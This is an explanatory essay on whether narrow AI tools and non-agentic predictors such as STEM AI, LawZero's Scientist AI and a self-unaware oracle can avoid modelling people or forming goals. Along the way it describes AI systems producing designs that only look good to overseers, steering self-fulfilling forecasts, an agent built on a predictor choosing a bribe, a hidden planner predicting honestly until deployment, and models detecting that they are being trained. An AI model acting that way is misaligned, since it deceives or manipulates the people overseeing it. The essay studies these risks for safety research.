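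These networks do consequentialist reasoning, at least roughly, within their games, whereas the Pong agents that followed the opponent's paddle may not have forecast anything. One likely reason is that simple habits are enough to win at Pong, while in Sokoban they soon leave a box stuck in a corner. A narrowly trained tool may therefore still plan, so the case for its safety has to rest on what it can plan about.

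### Has a narrow system learned about the outside world?

These chess and Sokoban studies are only weak evidence that such networks represent nothing outside the game. None of them reports such a representation, but none looked for one, and a probe detects only what researchers train it to detect. The features Lin and colleagues list all concern the board, such as threats to a queen or the squares a knight can reach, but the list is incomplete. Taufeeque and colleagues could not interpret 21 of their network's 96 grids.

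The networks' inputs give a better reason to expect that they represent nothing else. The computer's temperature has no effect on a Sokoban level, so a network that receives only the level cannot represent the temperature, and no probe could recover it. The same applies to a chess network that receives only positions, as long as the outside fact left no trace in them.

Human chess games do contain such traces. Adam Karvonen trained a language model to continue written records of chess games, and reported in 2024 that it had learned to estimate how skilled the players were. A player's skill is a fact about a person, and the model had learned to infer it from nothing but chess moves. In the notation used earlier,

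*I*(next human move; player's skill | position) > 0

because a beginner and a grandmaster will often play different moves in the same position. The best move is the same for both. Karvonen's model had to predict what people would play, so estimating their skill improved its score. Leela has to find good moves, and knowing who reached the position wouldn't help.

The clearest example of a game-trained network representing something about people is a chess model that estimates players' skill. Its task was not closed, even though all its data were chess moves. Ngo and simon would expect this result, since training rewarded the model for learning a fact from outside the game. It is also a warning to developers, who could easily have assumed that a model trained only on chess notation would learn only about chess. Estimating a player's skill is still very far from planning to influence that player.

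Researchers could test Ngo's prediction directly by adding an outside fact to a network's inputs and not rewarding the network for using it. For example, the fusion engineers could add the time of day to their solver's training data, after checking that it was unrelated to the plasma, and then use a probe to look for it inside the trained solver. They would need to compare the result with an untrained copy, because some input information passes through any network. If the time was harder to read from the trained solver than from the copy, training would have removed information that the solver didn't need for its task.

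## Can an AI learn physics without learning about people and itself?

The fusion engineers can keep the time of day out of their plasma solver by not entering it. Keeping information about people out of an AI that does physics, chemistry and engineering in general would be much harder, because people wrote, measured or chose nearly everything it could learn from. Some alignment researchers have proposed trying anyway, hoping that an AI could become very good at science without learning enough about people to deceive them.

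### Why leave people out?

In *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019), Kumar of DeepMind and Garrabrant of Yudkowsky's institute asked researchers to put more work into AI that doesn't rely on human models. A human model is whatever an AI learns about what people want, approve of or do.

They begin with the problem of checking an AI's work. Suppose a city wants an AI to design its transport network, and officials first test it on invented cities, where its designs look good. Those designs probably are good if the AI knows about transport but not about officials, but if it also knows what officials like, it may have found designs that only look good.

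For example, suppose half of the AI's designs are bad, and the officials approve every good design and one in ten bad ones. Then 91% of the approved designs are good. Now suppose the AI has learned which faults the officials overlook, so they approve eight in ten bad designs. Then only 56% of the approved designs are good, although the officials are as careful as before.

Leaving people out doesn't remove this problem completely. If the officials keep sending the AI back for repairs until they see no faults, they may end up with an AI whose faults they can't see. Kumar and Garrabrant think this pressure is weaker, because it acts only when someone rejects a version.

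They also worry about ordinary programming errors. A bug can make an AI that represents what people want aim for the opposite. This happened on a small scale at OpenAI in 2019, when it was training its language model GPT-2 on people's ratings. A change to the code reversed the sign of the reward, and also of a penalty that normally kept the text natural. The model still wrote fluent text, but it now aimed for the lowest ratings. Raters had been told to rate sexually explicit text very low, so the model soon wrote nothing else. The staff were asleep during the training and only discovered the problem after it had finished.

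Kumar and Garrabrant also describe human modelling as "very close to human manipulation in design space". One reader objected that if a police data scientist trained a simple statistical model to predict which crimes detectives will solve, nobody would cancel the project for being close to a program that plans the perfect crime.

In a 2021 conversation with Rohin Shah, Garrabrant explained the closeness differently, saying that an overseer would struggle to tell the two apart. He thought that with 20 years of serious effort, researchers might learn to distinguish an AI that is thinking about physics from one that is thinking about people. He saw no hope of distinguishing an AI that models people for legitimate reasons from one that models them to manipulate them. A ban on all thinking about people would then be easier to enforce than a ban on manipulation. The police example doesn't count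 against this version, because a person can read every number in a simple statistical model.

### Shah's objections

Shah agreed that an AI is harder to oversee when its task is close to manipulation. But he thought the amount an AI learns about people depends mainly on its task, and much less on who trains it. A physics AI needs to know little about people even if people give it feedback, while a marketing AI needs to know a lot.

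Judging how an AI reached its results, as well as the results themselves, can catch a bad method before it does harm. But Shah conceded during the conversation that these judgements also contain information about the judges. He guessed that they might multiply a physics AI's information about people by ten, a number he admitted to making up, but add only 1% to a marketing AI's. Developers of a physics AI would therefore have to choose between using one of their main safety measures and limiting what the AI learns about people.

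Shah's larger objection was that an AI with nobody to learn from would need something like evolution to discover how to reason. He expected learning from people to be so much easier that it would usually outcompete this approach, though he accepted AlphaFold as a case where AI does good science without learning from people. Garrabrant agreed that the evolutionary approach had its own danger, since the resulting reasoning might be alien and hard to follow.

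Shah also expected the safety advantage to reverse at very high levels of intelligence. A science AI somewhat smarter than people couldn't successfully betray them without understanding them. But a vastly smarter one, if it had goals, would probably seek more resources, which would give it a reason to study the outside world. It might then learn about people quickly. Garrabrant replied that he didn't want to rely on such systems forever. Shah's objection barely applies to the plasma solver, because it depends on the AI having goals that extend beyond its domain.

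A commenter on Kumar and Garrabrant's post argued that avoiding human models must make an AI less useful. Each bit of information about what people want halves the range of things an AI might do, so 20 bits pick out about one behaviour in a million. The most useful AI would have the most bits, and such an AI would understand people very well. This argument is convincing for a personal assistant or the reactor manager. The solver is different because the engineers supply the bits when they write down the equation, and the solver never has to learn why they want the equation solved. Kumar and Garrabrant acknowledge that nobody knows how to turn most vague wishes into exact tasks without an AI that models people.

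### STEM AI

*An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) describes a specific version of the idea, called STEM AI. Developers would train a model only on abstract problems in science, engineering and mathematics, and use transparency tools, which examine a network's internal workings, to make sure it isn't modeling anything else. Hubinger, who was then at Yudkowsky's institute, evaluated the proposal with four tests.

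| Test | Question | Verdict on STEM AI |
|---|---|---|
| Outer alignment | Would we like a model that really pursued the training objective? | Probably not |
| Inner alignment | How does training make sure that the model pursues this objective and not another? | Unclear |
| Training competitiveness | Could a leading team afford to train it without losing its lead? | Depends on how well machine learning copes with science |
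| Performance competitiveness | Would the finished AI do what people want advanced AI for? | Perhaps the biggest weakness |

Hubinger's verdict on outer alignment is about the best possible STEM AI, with no limit on its ability. He expects such a system to have instrumental goals, such as getting more computing power, that bring it into conflict with people. Both he and simon can be right, because simon's argument about closed domains concerns what gradient descent actually finds. Hubinger also allows that STEM AI could be safe overall if developers stop it from forming such a model.

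Inner alignment is difficult because a model limited to science could still create another model without that limit. Suppose the engineers ask a STEM AI for the best program to control their reactor. It might design a program that learns as it runs, and that program might learn about the operators. Hubinger suggests that developers could either prevent the model from doing any internal search for good outcomes or make sure that every such search is myopic, meaning that it scores each output by a fixed standard, regardless of what the output leads to. He hopes that either would be easier in an AI that doesn't model people, because modelling an agent may make a system more like one.

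The Sokoban networks suggest that banning all internal search would have serious drawbacks, since they learned to plan without being explicitly trained to. If a system is scored only on results within its domain, a better fit is myopia, which means ignoring what happens after it gives its answer. A solver can search extensively for numbers that satisfy an equation without modeling what engineers will do with them.

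In 2020, Hubinger left open whether a STEM AI would be competitive to train. Since then, general models trained on human writing have taken the lead in mathematics, as we would expect from Shah's argument. On performance, Hubinger thought that technologies such as protein folding might be valuable enough on their own. But a STEM AI couldn't help align other AI systems, because its safety comes from not thinking about people. It could therefore advance the technology for building dangerous AI without making that AI any safer.

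### From proofs to experiments

"Science" covers tasks that require very different kinds of knowledge. In their 2021 conversation, Ngo and Yudkowsky discussed three that form a rough ranking, from least to most dangerous:

1. **Formal proof.** The AI looks for steps that a checking program will accept. It doesn't need to represent anything physical.
2. **Analysing data from a particle collider that the AI neither built nor ran.** The AI now has to form hypotheses about the real world, and to work back from records to their causes. Nothing it does affects the data.
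3. **Active science.** The AI also designs the experiments, so it has to plan and to predict how the world will respond to its choices.

Yudkowsky called analysing such data "more dangerous than math but maybe less dangerous than active science". An AI doing any of these tasks needs some knowledge of people if they have to understand and judge its results.

To see what designing experiments adds, suppose the fusion engineers have two equally likely explanations for a sudden loss of heat. Under either explanation, raising the magnet current has a 50% chance of stopping the loss, so trying it would tell them nothing. Injecting cold gas has a 90% chance of stopping it under one explanation and a 10% chance under the other. The expected information from the gas test is

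1 − *H*(0.9) ≈ 0.53 bits

where *H*(0.9) is the uncertainty about a result that has a 90% chance. An AI that picks the gas test for this reason has forecast the results of two actions and chosen between them. That is consequentialist reasoning about a real machine, which an AI reading old collider records never has to do.

The forecasts can still cover only the plasma. They start to involve people when the AI also has to get its experiments done, for instance by persuading an operator to repeat a run.

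Ngo saw modelling the real world as a matter of degree. He put physics equations that are barely separable from mathematics at one end, and humans moving about in physical bodies at the other. A file of results from the Large Hadron Collider is sensory experience in a sense, but it is very different from live video from one's own body. Ngo thought an AI could solve scientific problems using data more like the file than the video, with very little awareness of being an AI in training. He saw acting on the world as also a matter of degree, and thought good science requires much less of it than running a company.

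Yudkowsky answered that the amount mattered less than the underlying abilities. For people in the sixteenth century, making one mRNA vaccine would be almost as hard as making a hundred million, because they lacked everything needed to make the first. He also distinguished between an AI that must model itself to do science and one that is only close enough to modelling itself that it could start doing so by accident. He suspected that people use their ability to infer hidden causes even when they do mathematics. If AI does the same, proving theorems and doing science are more alike than they seem.

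The vaccine comparison assumes that planning experiments takes one general ability. Yudkowsky himself described a possible halfway point, an AI that reasons about cause and effect "across only this one preprogrammed domain" in a separate part of its machinery. The Sokoban networks come close to this, although their domain was learned, not preprogrammed. They forecast where a push will send a box, with no sign that they can forecast anything else. This is evidence for Ngo's view, but only from a very simple domain.

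A reader of the conversation proposed an AI that would design things from a very limited description of the world, "basically just physics and chemistry". Yudkowsky's example of a pivotal act was to build self-replicating microscopic machines that destroy the chips that AI runs on. The reader suggested that developers could hide enough about the world and human biology to stop the AI from taking over, and use only designs that they could test to their satisfaction in simulations and isolated environments.

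This is a sensible way to design a magnet or a catalyst, but it suits Yudkowsky's machines badly because they would have to work outdoors, among living things and buildings. A designer that knows nothing about these could produce machines that accidentally harm them, and a test in an isolated chamber might not reveal the danger. How much developers can safely hide depends on where the product has to work.

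### Removing a subject from the training data

All these proposals assume that developers can control what an AI knows by controlling its data. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep Ignorance* on a much narrower subject than people, by trying to produce language models that lacked knowledge related to biological weapons.

The researchers trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens of text. A program first flagged every document that contained at least two terms from a list. These documents made up about 8% of the main training set. In the strictest version, the researchers removed all of them. In a milder one, a small language model checked the flagged documents from the last stage of training and put back those that seemed harmless. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training.

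The filtered models did no better than chance on a test that made them assess each possible answer separately, and their scores on unrelated subjects didn't noticeably fall. The researchers then tried to teach the models the removed subject by training them on scientific text about it. The models substantially resisted this through 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens, whereas methods that suppress knowledge in a finished model usually fail within several hundred steps. The suppression method they used for comparison wore off even when they trained the model on ordinary Wikipedia articles, while the filtered models didn't learn the subject from them.

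This suggests a way to tell real ignorance from hidden knowledge. If a model needs only a little training to become good at a subject, it probably already had most of the knowledge.

But the filtered models still answered well when a question came with a summary of the relevant research paper. A science AI that reads ordinary language could likewise use a document about its operators, even if its training data had never mentioned them. The plasma solver accepts only magnet currents and pressures, so it can't read such a document.

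O'Brien and colleagues also suspect that filtering works for precise facts but not for general tendencies, such as writing abusive text or going along with harmful requests. Other researchers had removed toxic text from training data and found that the resulting models were sometimes easier to attack. Similarly, removing facts about people might not remove a tendency to look for ways around obstacles.

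The tests were limited because the models were weak even for their size, and the researchers measured knowledge with multiple-choice questions, not laboratory work. Always choosing the longest of the four answers scored 46% on the original questions, so the researchers removed questions that a model could guess.

Filtering out information about people would be much harder. The facts that O'Brien and colleagues removed appear in a small share of documents, but every document that a person wrote contains some information about people. A filter for words such as "she", "want" and "said" would flag nearly everything except tables and equations. Developers who want an AI that is ignorant of people therefore have to start with equations, simulations and measurements instead of filtering the internet. Kumar and Garrabrant similarly expected an AI trained in a computer-generated world to be much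 less likely to develop models of humans than one trained on people's text and videos.

### Working out what was left out

Even a careful filter can leave indirect evidence behind. Treutlein and colleagues (2024) showed in *Connecting the Dots* that language models could already piece such evidence together. The researchers gave five cities meaningless names, such as City 50337, and trained GPT-3.5 on about 25,000 statements of their distances and directions from known cities. One statement put City 50337 at 16,900 km from Sydney. The researchers used only known cities at least 2,000 km away, so that the model couldn't identify a city from a close neighbour.

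One distance places the unknown city on a circle around Sydney. A second distance leaves two possible points, and a third usually determines which is right. No single training document contained enough information to identify the city, yet the model could often identify City 50337 as Paris, place it in France and describe what people ate there, without writing out any reasoning. In other experiments, models trained only on individual coin flips could identify whether the coin was biased, and models trained only on pairs of numbers could write the function connecting them.

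The ability was unreliable. For example, GPT-3.5 failed to learn some of the functions. But GPT-4 did better on every task where the researchers compared the two, which suggests that stronger models are better at such inferences. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) describes similar later results. Models could describe the behaviour that researchers were training them to show, so they had learned something about themselves that no training document stated.

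However, GPT-3.5 had learned a great deal about Paris before the experiment, and the distances only linked the new name to that city. A network trained only on distances might place City 50337 correctly among the other cities, but it would have no facts about France to connect to it. This kind of inference is therefore a bigger problem for a general model with a few subjects removed than for a network trained only on physics.

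### Traces of people in physics data

Physics data also contain clues about the people who produced them. Kumar and Garrabrant point out that even abstract puzzles carry some information about whoever set them. For a physics AI, the clues could come from units, instruments, file formats and the choice of problems.

Knowing about the metre and the second would do little to help an AI deceive people. French scientists originally defined the metre as one ten-millionth of the distance from the North Pole to the equator, and the second was originally a fraction of the Earth's day. A system that sees the speed of light written as 299,792,458 might work out that whoever chose the units didn't start from the laws of physics. The engineers can remove even this clue by rescaling the numbers.

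Instruments can also record events outside the experiment. In the 1990s, physicists at CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, found small disturbances in the energy of their collider's beams. Stray electric current from nearby trains caused the disturbances, which stopped for a few hours at night when the trains did. An AI that had to predict the beam energy would therefore score better if it learned something like the railway timetable, even if it had neither built nor run the collider.

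File formats can reveal facts about computers. The engineers can delete dates and software names from the top of a file, but rounding is harder to remove. Scientific programs commonly store numbers to about 16 digits, which leaves tiny errors in a simulation's results. If the engineers score a network on how exactly it reproduces those results, it can score slightly higher by modelling the arithmetic of the computer that produced them, which may be the same kind of computer the network runs on. Copying the errors doesn't help if the engineers instead score the network on how well its answer satisfies the equation.

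The choice of problems is the hardest clue to remove. A collection full of steel and copper at room temperature shows what the people who wrote the problems build and roughly where they live. The radiation limit that the fusion engineers entered for the site fence implies that radiation harms something on the other side. The engineers could train the AI on random problems, but it would get less practice with the materials they use.

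One commenter on Kumar and Garrabrant's post thought that almost every concept people use is implicitly human, with quantum field theory as a possible exception. Another replied that the aim is to avoid particular dangers, not to make an AI independent of people in every way. The reply is right, because knowing that somebody likes steel doesn't bring an AI any closer to deceiving them.

A clue matters more if using it improves the AI's score and the AI knows enough to interpret it. The disturbance from trains near Geneva meets the first condition but not the second. A network could learn that the disturbance comes and goes each day without having any concept of trains or passengers.

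A STEM AI trained on all of engineering could interpret much more. Door heights, seat belts and noise limits describe a human body fairly well, but they reveal little about what people believe or how they respond to a message, which an AI would need to know to deceive people. Problems about passwords, warning signs and control panels reveal more about how people think and behave, because engineers design these things around people's mistakes. Developers could leave out these problems and still keep most of physics. Leaving out chip design and machine learning, which would teach the AI about systems like itself, would be a bigger loss.

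Researchers could adapt the method of O'Brien and colleagues to measure how close a physics AI is to understanding people. They could train a network that has already learned physics and an untrained copy on the same records of human behaviour, then compare how fast they learn. The physics network should learn much faster if Yudkowsky's argument about red and blue cars is right, and only slightly faster if Ngo's is. Bids in an auction would make a better test than the paths of pedestrians, which a physics network might quickly learn to predict simply because pedestrians are moving bodies.

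## Could an AI know the world and still pursue no ends in it?

Keeping an AI ignorant of people leaves out much of what it could usefully learn. An alternative is to let it learn about everything, including people and itself, but train it to have no goals. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposed such a system, called Scientist AI. It would explain what people observe and estimate how likely things are, leaving all action to others. Bengio, a computer scientist who won the 2018 Turing Award, founded the non-profit LawZero in 2025 to build Scientist AI.

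### How Scientist AI would work

The 2025 design has two parts. A world model generates theories that could explain the data, and an inference machine uses the theories to answer questions with probabilities. It doesn't pick one theory and trust it. It averages over all of them, giving more weight to theories that explain the data better:

*P*(answer | data) = Σ *P*(theory | data) × *P*(answer | theory)

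Suppose the fusion engineers want to know whether the steel in their reactor wall will crack within a year. One theory is that heat caused earlier cracks, another is that radiation did, and at first the two are equally likely. Then a test gives a result that had a 60% chance under the heat theory and a 20% chance under the radiation theory. This raises the probability of the heat theory to 75%. If the chance of a crack within the year is 80% under the heat theory and 20% under the radiation theory, the overall chance is 0.75 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.2, or 65%.

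An agent might try to settle the matter by running another test. LawZero's system would instead leave the question open and keep averaging, according to its non-technical overview, *The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026). The engineers could still ask it which test would be most informative and run that test themselves.

Much of the data would be text, which people write to persuade, sell or entertain. A language model that learns to continue such text also learns to imitate people pursuing those aims. LawZero's remedy is contextualization, which means rewriting each claim as a record of who made it. If a supplier promises in a brochure that its steel will last 30 years, the training data record only that the supplier promised this, which is true even if the steel fails in five. The system must separately estimate, from all the evidence, whether the steel will last.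 Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, reserve plain statements of fact for direct measurements, the results of computations and proofs. They set out what contextualization must achieve but don't supply a finished method.

In this newer version, a predictor supplies the probabilities and an explainer generates intermediate statements to consider, such as "the steel contains too much sulphur". The predictor evaluates each statement itself. Ordinary code then uses the predictor to estimate how much releasing the answer would raise the odds of a harm that people have specified, and withholds the answer if the increase is too large. The same check could act as a guardrail for other AI systems by blocking actions that the predictor rates as too risky.

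### Why its designers expect no goals to form

Fornasiere and colleagues argue that a network has no goals when training starts, because its parameters are random and pursuing a lasting goal takes many coordinated choices that are very unlikely to arise by chance. The target of training is the average over theories, which depends only on the data and the theories' starting weights. The danger is that the network picks up a goal during training, on the way to that target.

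To prevent this, LawZero requires training to be consequence-invariant, meaning that it never rewards or penalises the predictor for what its answers cause. The predictor learns from a fixed set of records. If it forecasts cracks and the engineers change the steel in response, this doesn't affect its training. The records used to train a later version may include the change, but only as another fact to explain.

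The rule also applies to how developers choose between predictors. If they train two and keep the one whose advice led to more finished reactors, they have selected for consequences. They have to choose by how well each predictor fits the fixed data. A company that sells predictions would find this hard, because keeping the predictor that pleases customers more also selects for consequences.

Bengio and colleagues also prove a bound on the risk:

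*P*(training produces a dangerous predictor) ≤ *C* × *R*

A predictor is dangerous here if its answers, even after the guardrail has checked them, raise the odds of the specified harm above a set limit. *R* is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group of untrained networks with about the same error. *C* is the largest factor by which training can multiply this share.

They expect *R* to be tiny because serious harm would take many coordinated errors. In their example, a predictor guards a mental-health chatbot, and severe harm requires it to misjudge 100 turns of conversation with each of 100 users. If 1% of predictors make any given error and the errors are independent, the share that makes all 10,000 errors is 10<sup>−20,000</sup>.

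The result of that calculation depends almost entirely on the assumption that the errors are independent. One mistaken belief, such as that flattery is harmless, could cause all 10,000 errors, and then the share might be close to 1%. Bengio and colleagues say that the figure is only illustrative and that the theorem doesn't assume independence, but they also say that nobody can compute *R* or *C* directly in practice. The proof is a few lines of algebra, so the case for safety depends on their informal reasons for thinking that both numbers are small.

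### What LawZero has produced

According to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, LawZero started with $40 million from philanthropists and, as of November 2026, planned to demonstrate its first working products in 2027. The first is meant to be a guardrail for other companies' AI. The Korea Times' *'We're losing control,' says AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio* (2026) reports a further CAN$300 million from the governments of Canada and Germany.

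So far, the case for Scientist AI is theoretical, and Bengio and colleagues leave tests of its main assumptions to future work. The experiment LawZero lists among its research tested existing language models. The researchers disturbed a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally, while it processed one sentence, and then asked the model which sentence was affected. Models with 8 to 32 billion parameters could identify the sentence, often with perfect accuracy. One disturbance imitated dropout, a technique that switches off parts of a network during training, so the researchers discuss whether a model could use such a signal to recognise that it is being trained.

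### An oracle with no concept of itself

*The Self-Unaware AI Oracle* (2019), an earlier paper by AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes, proposes another way to separate knowledge from goals. Its system would learn by predicting hidden parts of a huge body of data, such as the whole internet. The system's world model could include anything except a concept of "me". It might learn from news stories that an AI project is running on a supercomputer in Mexico, but it would not connect that project with itself. Scientist AI is supposed to predict the effects of its answers accurately while having no stake in them, whereas Byrnes's oracle would not represent its calculations as having effects at all.

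Such an oracle doesn't recognize that anyone is asking it a question, so people would need a separate program to query it. To find a cure for cancer, Byrnes would have the program search the world model for the most likely scenario in which someone discovers a cure within ten years. In that scenario, a university scientist might combine immune therapy X with blood therapy Y. The program would save this to disk and stop, and people would then try the combination themselves.

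Byrnes looked for ways this could go wrong. If the operators ask only for a future in which cancer is cured, the AI might describe one in which a plague has killed everyone. They would reject that, but the next scenario might include a promising drug and leave out that it starts such a plague. He suggests checking that each scenario is reasonably probable and asking follow-up questions, such as how the drug would affect lifespans.

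The danger grows as the request gets harder. Suppose the model assigns the two therapies a one in 1,000 chance of ending cancer within ten years, and a deadly plague a one in a million chance, so the search returns the therapies. If the operators instead want cancer gone within a month, the chance of a cure might fall to one in a billion, while the chance of the plague falls only to about one in 120 million. The plague is now the most likely scenario, even though the oracle has no aim of causing harm. Setting a minimum probability for acceptable scenarios would rule it out.

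A second query, for a cure for Alzheimer's disease, raises a different problem. Once the cancer cure is in the news, the most likely way for anyone to cure Alzheimer's may be to ask the famous oracle in Mexico. The oracle then has to predict its own answer, and if it wrongly predicts a manipulative one, the operators will read that manipulative answer. Byrnes thought this error very unlikely, but he would still ask for a scenario in which people without access to any AI oracle find the cure.

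Rohin Shah agreed that an oracle like this would probably avoid the dangers of agents, but he thought nobody knew how to build one. A system that affects the world can often predict the world better if it knows about its own effects, so training for accuracy may produce the self-knowledge that the design is meant to exclude. LawZero's experiment somewhat supports Shah's view, because the models could detect changes to their own activations. But it doesn't show that they understood how their outputs affect anything, and Byrnes worried about systems that know both what they are doing and what effects it will have.

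### Predicting people who have goals

Arbital warns that removing consequentialist reasoning from an advanced AI may also remove much of its usefulness, because working out how to reach an outcome is very close to what makes such an AI useful. In one of its examples, an AI that imitates a person must represent planning somewhere inside itself if the person plans. A predictor must do the same, since it can't forecast which night a burglar will choose without working out what the guard's rounds mean for someone who wants to get in.

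Bengio and colleagues reply that a system can model an agent without being one. The burglar's goal affects the probability that he comes on Tuesday, but the predictor doesn't choose its answer to help him. A language model that continues the burglar's diary might write out the next part of his plan, whereas Scientist AI would treat the diary as evidence about what he is likely to do.

This is a good answer to the worry that the predictor will adopt the burglar's goal. But someone could still ask what an expert burglar would do in their position and get a usable plan. Fornasiere and colleagues suggest that public users should not be able to ask how agents behave. That would also rule out many harmless questions, such as how a supplier will respond to a late payment.

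### Forecasts that make themselves true

A forecast can change what it predicts. Suppose investors read an AI's forecast of whether they will fund the fusion project, and are more likely to fund it if the forecast is high. Bengio and colleagues give an abstract example that fits this case. In it, the true chance equals the published forecast, except that it never goes below 25% or above 75%. The last column below gives the average squared error, a common score for forecasts in which lower is better.

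| Published forecast | True chance of funding | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 25% | 0.21 |
| 25% | 25% | 0.19 |
| 50% | 50% | 0.25 |
| 75% | 75% | 0.19 |
| 90% | 75% | 0.21 |

Publishing any forecast from 25% to 75% makes it accurate, so the AI can't choose among them by accuracy alone. If developers rewarded the AI for low error after publication, it would score best by publishing 25% or 75%, where the outcome is easiest to predict. Training would then favour steering the investors, even though the developers asked only for good forecasts.

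LawZero's solution is to ask the predictor hypothetical questions, such as how likely funding would be if the published forecast were 30%. The correct answer is 30%, and for a published forecast of 70% it is 70%. The predictor learns what each forecast would lead to, and separate code chooses which one to publish, using a rule that people can inspect. The rule might pick the forecast with the lowest predicted risk of harm, or the least committal one, which here would be 50%.

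A rule that minimises harm chooses a forecast based on the results that forecast is predicted to have, so the system as a whole still does consequentialist reasoning. The advantage is that people wrote the rule and can read it. The method also depends on accurate answers about forecasts that nobody published, and Fornasiere and colleagues call getting those answers an open problem.

An older proposal, the counterfactual oracle, predicts what would happen if nobody saw its answer. If investors who saw no forecast would fund a project 40% of the time, the right answer is 40%, and the oracle gains nothing by influencing them. But a commenter on the LessWrong post *Some reasons why a predictor wants to be a consequentialist* pointed out that receiving a blank answer may change how people behave. The prediction could then be a poor guide to what happens when they do see a forecast.

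### From predictor to agent

A predictor that can estimate how likely an action is to succeed needs very little code to become part of an agent. Suppose it gives the engineers a 22% chance of having a working reactor in ten years if they wait, 31% if they send the planning officer more evidence and 44% if they bribe the officer. A program that queries the predictor about each action and carries out the one with the highest number will pay the bribe. The predictor still has no goal, but the program and the predictor together choose actions for their outcomes. The commenter who raised the problem with blank answers also noted that people can do this without a program, by listing actions, asking about each and taking the one that scores best.

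In an interview that Robert Wiblin recorded in April 2026, Bengio accepted that an honest predictor can supply a policy if someone asks it which actions will achieve a goal. He plans to use this in an agent that asks the predictor for the probability that an action will achieve both the user's goal and a safety goal. If the safety goal rules out bribes, offering a bribe scores close to zero and sending more evidence scores highest. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) says that the current safety case doesn't cover agents built on the predictor.

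The safety goal then has to cover everything that matters. A rule against bribes might not cover a generous consulting contract for the planning officer's brother, and a program that compares thousands of actions is likely to find such gaps. Bengio and colleagues write that defining harm well enough to withstand such a search would "arguably already solve the alignment problem". They think their guardrail can work with an imperfect definition because training never pushes the predictor to exploit the gaps. An agent's search for high-scoring actions would push the agent to exploit them.

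Small risks can also add up. If each of 200 actions raises the odds of a disaster by 5%, a guardrail that checks them one at a time may approve them all. Together they multiply the odds by about 17,000, which turns a one-in-a-million chance into 1.7%. Bengio and colleagues recognise this problem and suggest a total risk budget shared by all the actions, but they leave the details to later work.

### Goal-seeking inside the predictor

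Goals could also arise without anyone adding them. Arbital gives the example of natural selection, which doesn't plan but selected for reproduction so strongly that it eventually produced humans, who plan. Training a system hard enough to make good predictions might likewise produce a planner inside the system. This might even be unavoidable, if predicting very well requires choosing which thoughts to pursue based on where they are likely to lead.

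*Some reasons why a predictor wants to be a consequentialist* develops this worry. A powerful predictor constantly decides which inputs to examine and which calculations to run, and training shapes these decisions to improve its predictions. The post argues that if the predictor later becomes able to take over more computing power, the natural extension is to use that ability to improve its predictions too.

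A commenter replied that gradient descent would work against this. If part of the network gives a slightly worse answer now to make later questions easier, its error on the current question goes up, so training weakens that part, and nothing rewards it for the later benefit. The post's defender answered that a clever enough planner would recognise training and predict honestly until developers deployed it. The commenter responded that a planner would make mistakes before it could recognise training reliably, and training would correct them. The commenter added that training might also fail to rule out a network that predicts honestly in training and then shows pictures of paperclips for ever, but that is no reason to expect one.

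The commenter is right that the post doesn't explain why training would produce a planner of this kind. Choosing which calculation to run next is also very different from planning to acquire computers. The Sokoban networks learned to plan and showed no sign of planning beyond their puzzle, but they had nothing else to plan about, whereas Scientist AI would have a model of the whole world. LawZero's own experiment makes the defender's scenario somewhat more plausible, because it suggests one way a network might detect training.

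LawZero hopes the explainer would expose hidden planning, because the predictor's reasoning would pass through statements that people can read. But Bengio and colleagues accept that a network could have beliefs that are never put into words. Developers would have to look for hidden planning inside a trained Scientist AI, as researchers did with the Sokoban networks.

### Ignorance or indifference

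The plasma solver and Scientist AI fail in different ways. Suppose training goes wrong and each ends up with the goal of getting more computing time. The solver can't plan to influence the people who own the computers, because it can't represent them. Scientist AI could already predict what would persuade them, and only the limits on its outputs would prevent it from acting on that. The systems also differ if someone connects each to a program that carries out the highest-scoring action. Connecting the solver produces an agent that adjusts magnets, while connecting Scientist AI produces one that can take people's responses into account when it plans.

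The solver's ignorance of the world also has a drawback. If the engineers consider releasing warm cooling water into a river, they can't learn from the solver that a town downstream gets its drinking water from the river. They could learn this from Scientist AI, which could also reveal that another AI's construction plan depends on deceiving a planning officer.

It is also easier to check for ignorance than for a lack of goals. The engineers can check the solver's inputs for traces of the planning officer. But checking Scientist AI's inputs can't show that it has no goals, because a predictor with a hidden goal could have learned from the same records.

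## How can a tool that pursues nothing still do harm?

Even if the fusion engineers confirm that their solver represents nothing about people and pursues nothing outside its equation, tools like it can still do harm. An automated search may find a design that works in a way nobody foresaw. Someone may use a correct answer to hurt people. Or people may trust a wrong answer.

### A circuit that worked as a radio

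The clearest examples of unforeseen designs come from evolutionary search, which, like natural selection, works without making forecasts. A computer generates random designs, scores each one, then copies the best with random changes and scores the copies.

*The Evolved Radio and its Implications* (Bird and Layzell, 2002) reports a search for an oscillator, a circuit whose voltage rises and falls at a steady rate. Engineers normally set the rate with a capacitor, which stores and releases charge. Layzell wanted 25,000 cycles a second from only ten transistors and a board of switches for connecting them. A computer set the switches for each design and scored the real circuit's output:

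score = *a* + *k* × (*f*<sub>min</sub> / *f*<sub>max</sub>) × (*f*<sub>target</sub> − |*f*<sub>target</sub> − *f*|)

Here *a* is the strength of the signal, *f* is its average frequency and *k* is a constant. The fraction compares the lowest and highest of 20 frequency readings, so it is largest when the signal is steady. Layzell rewarded strength even when the signal was only noise, because random circuits almost never oscillate and the search would otherwise have had nothing to build on.

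Half of the 20 runs produced working oscillators. Some other circuits scored well without oscillating stably. They seem to have amplified radio signals from nearby computers, using the board's metal tracks as an aerial. The signals only had to stay steady for the two thousandths of a second in which the computer took its readings. Layzell had guarded against the 50-cycle hum of the mains supply by giving no credit for frequencies that low, but the score had no similar rule for radio signals.

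Other circuits depended on other equipment in the room. Some oscillators stopped when someone unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby workbench. In earlier experiments, circuits worked only while connected to the oscilloscope Layzell used to measure them, which gave them a path to zero volts.

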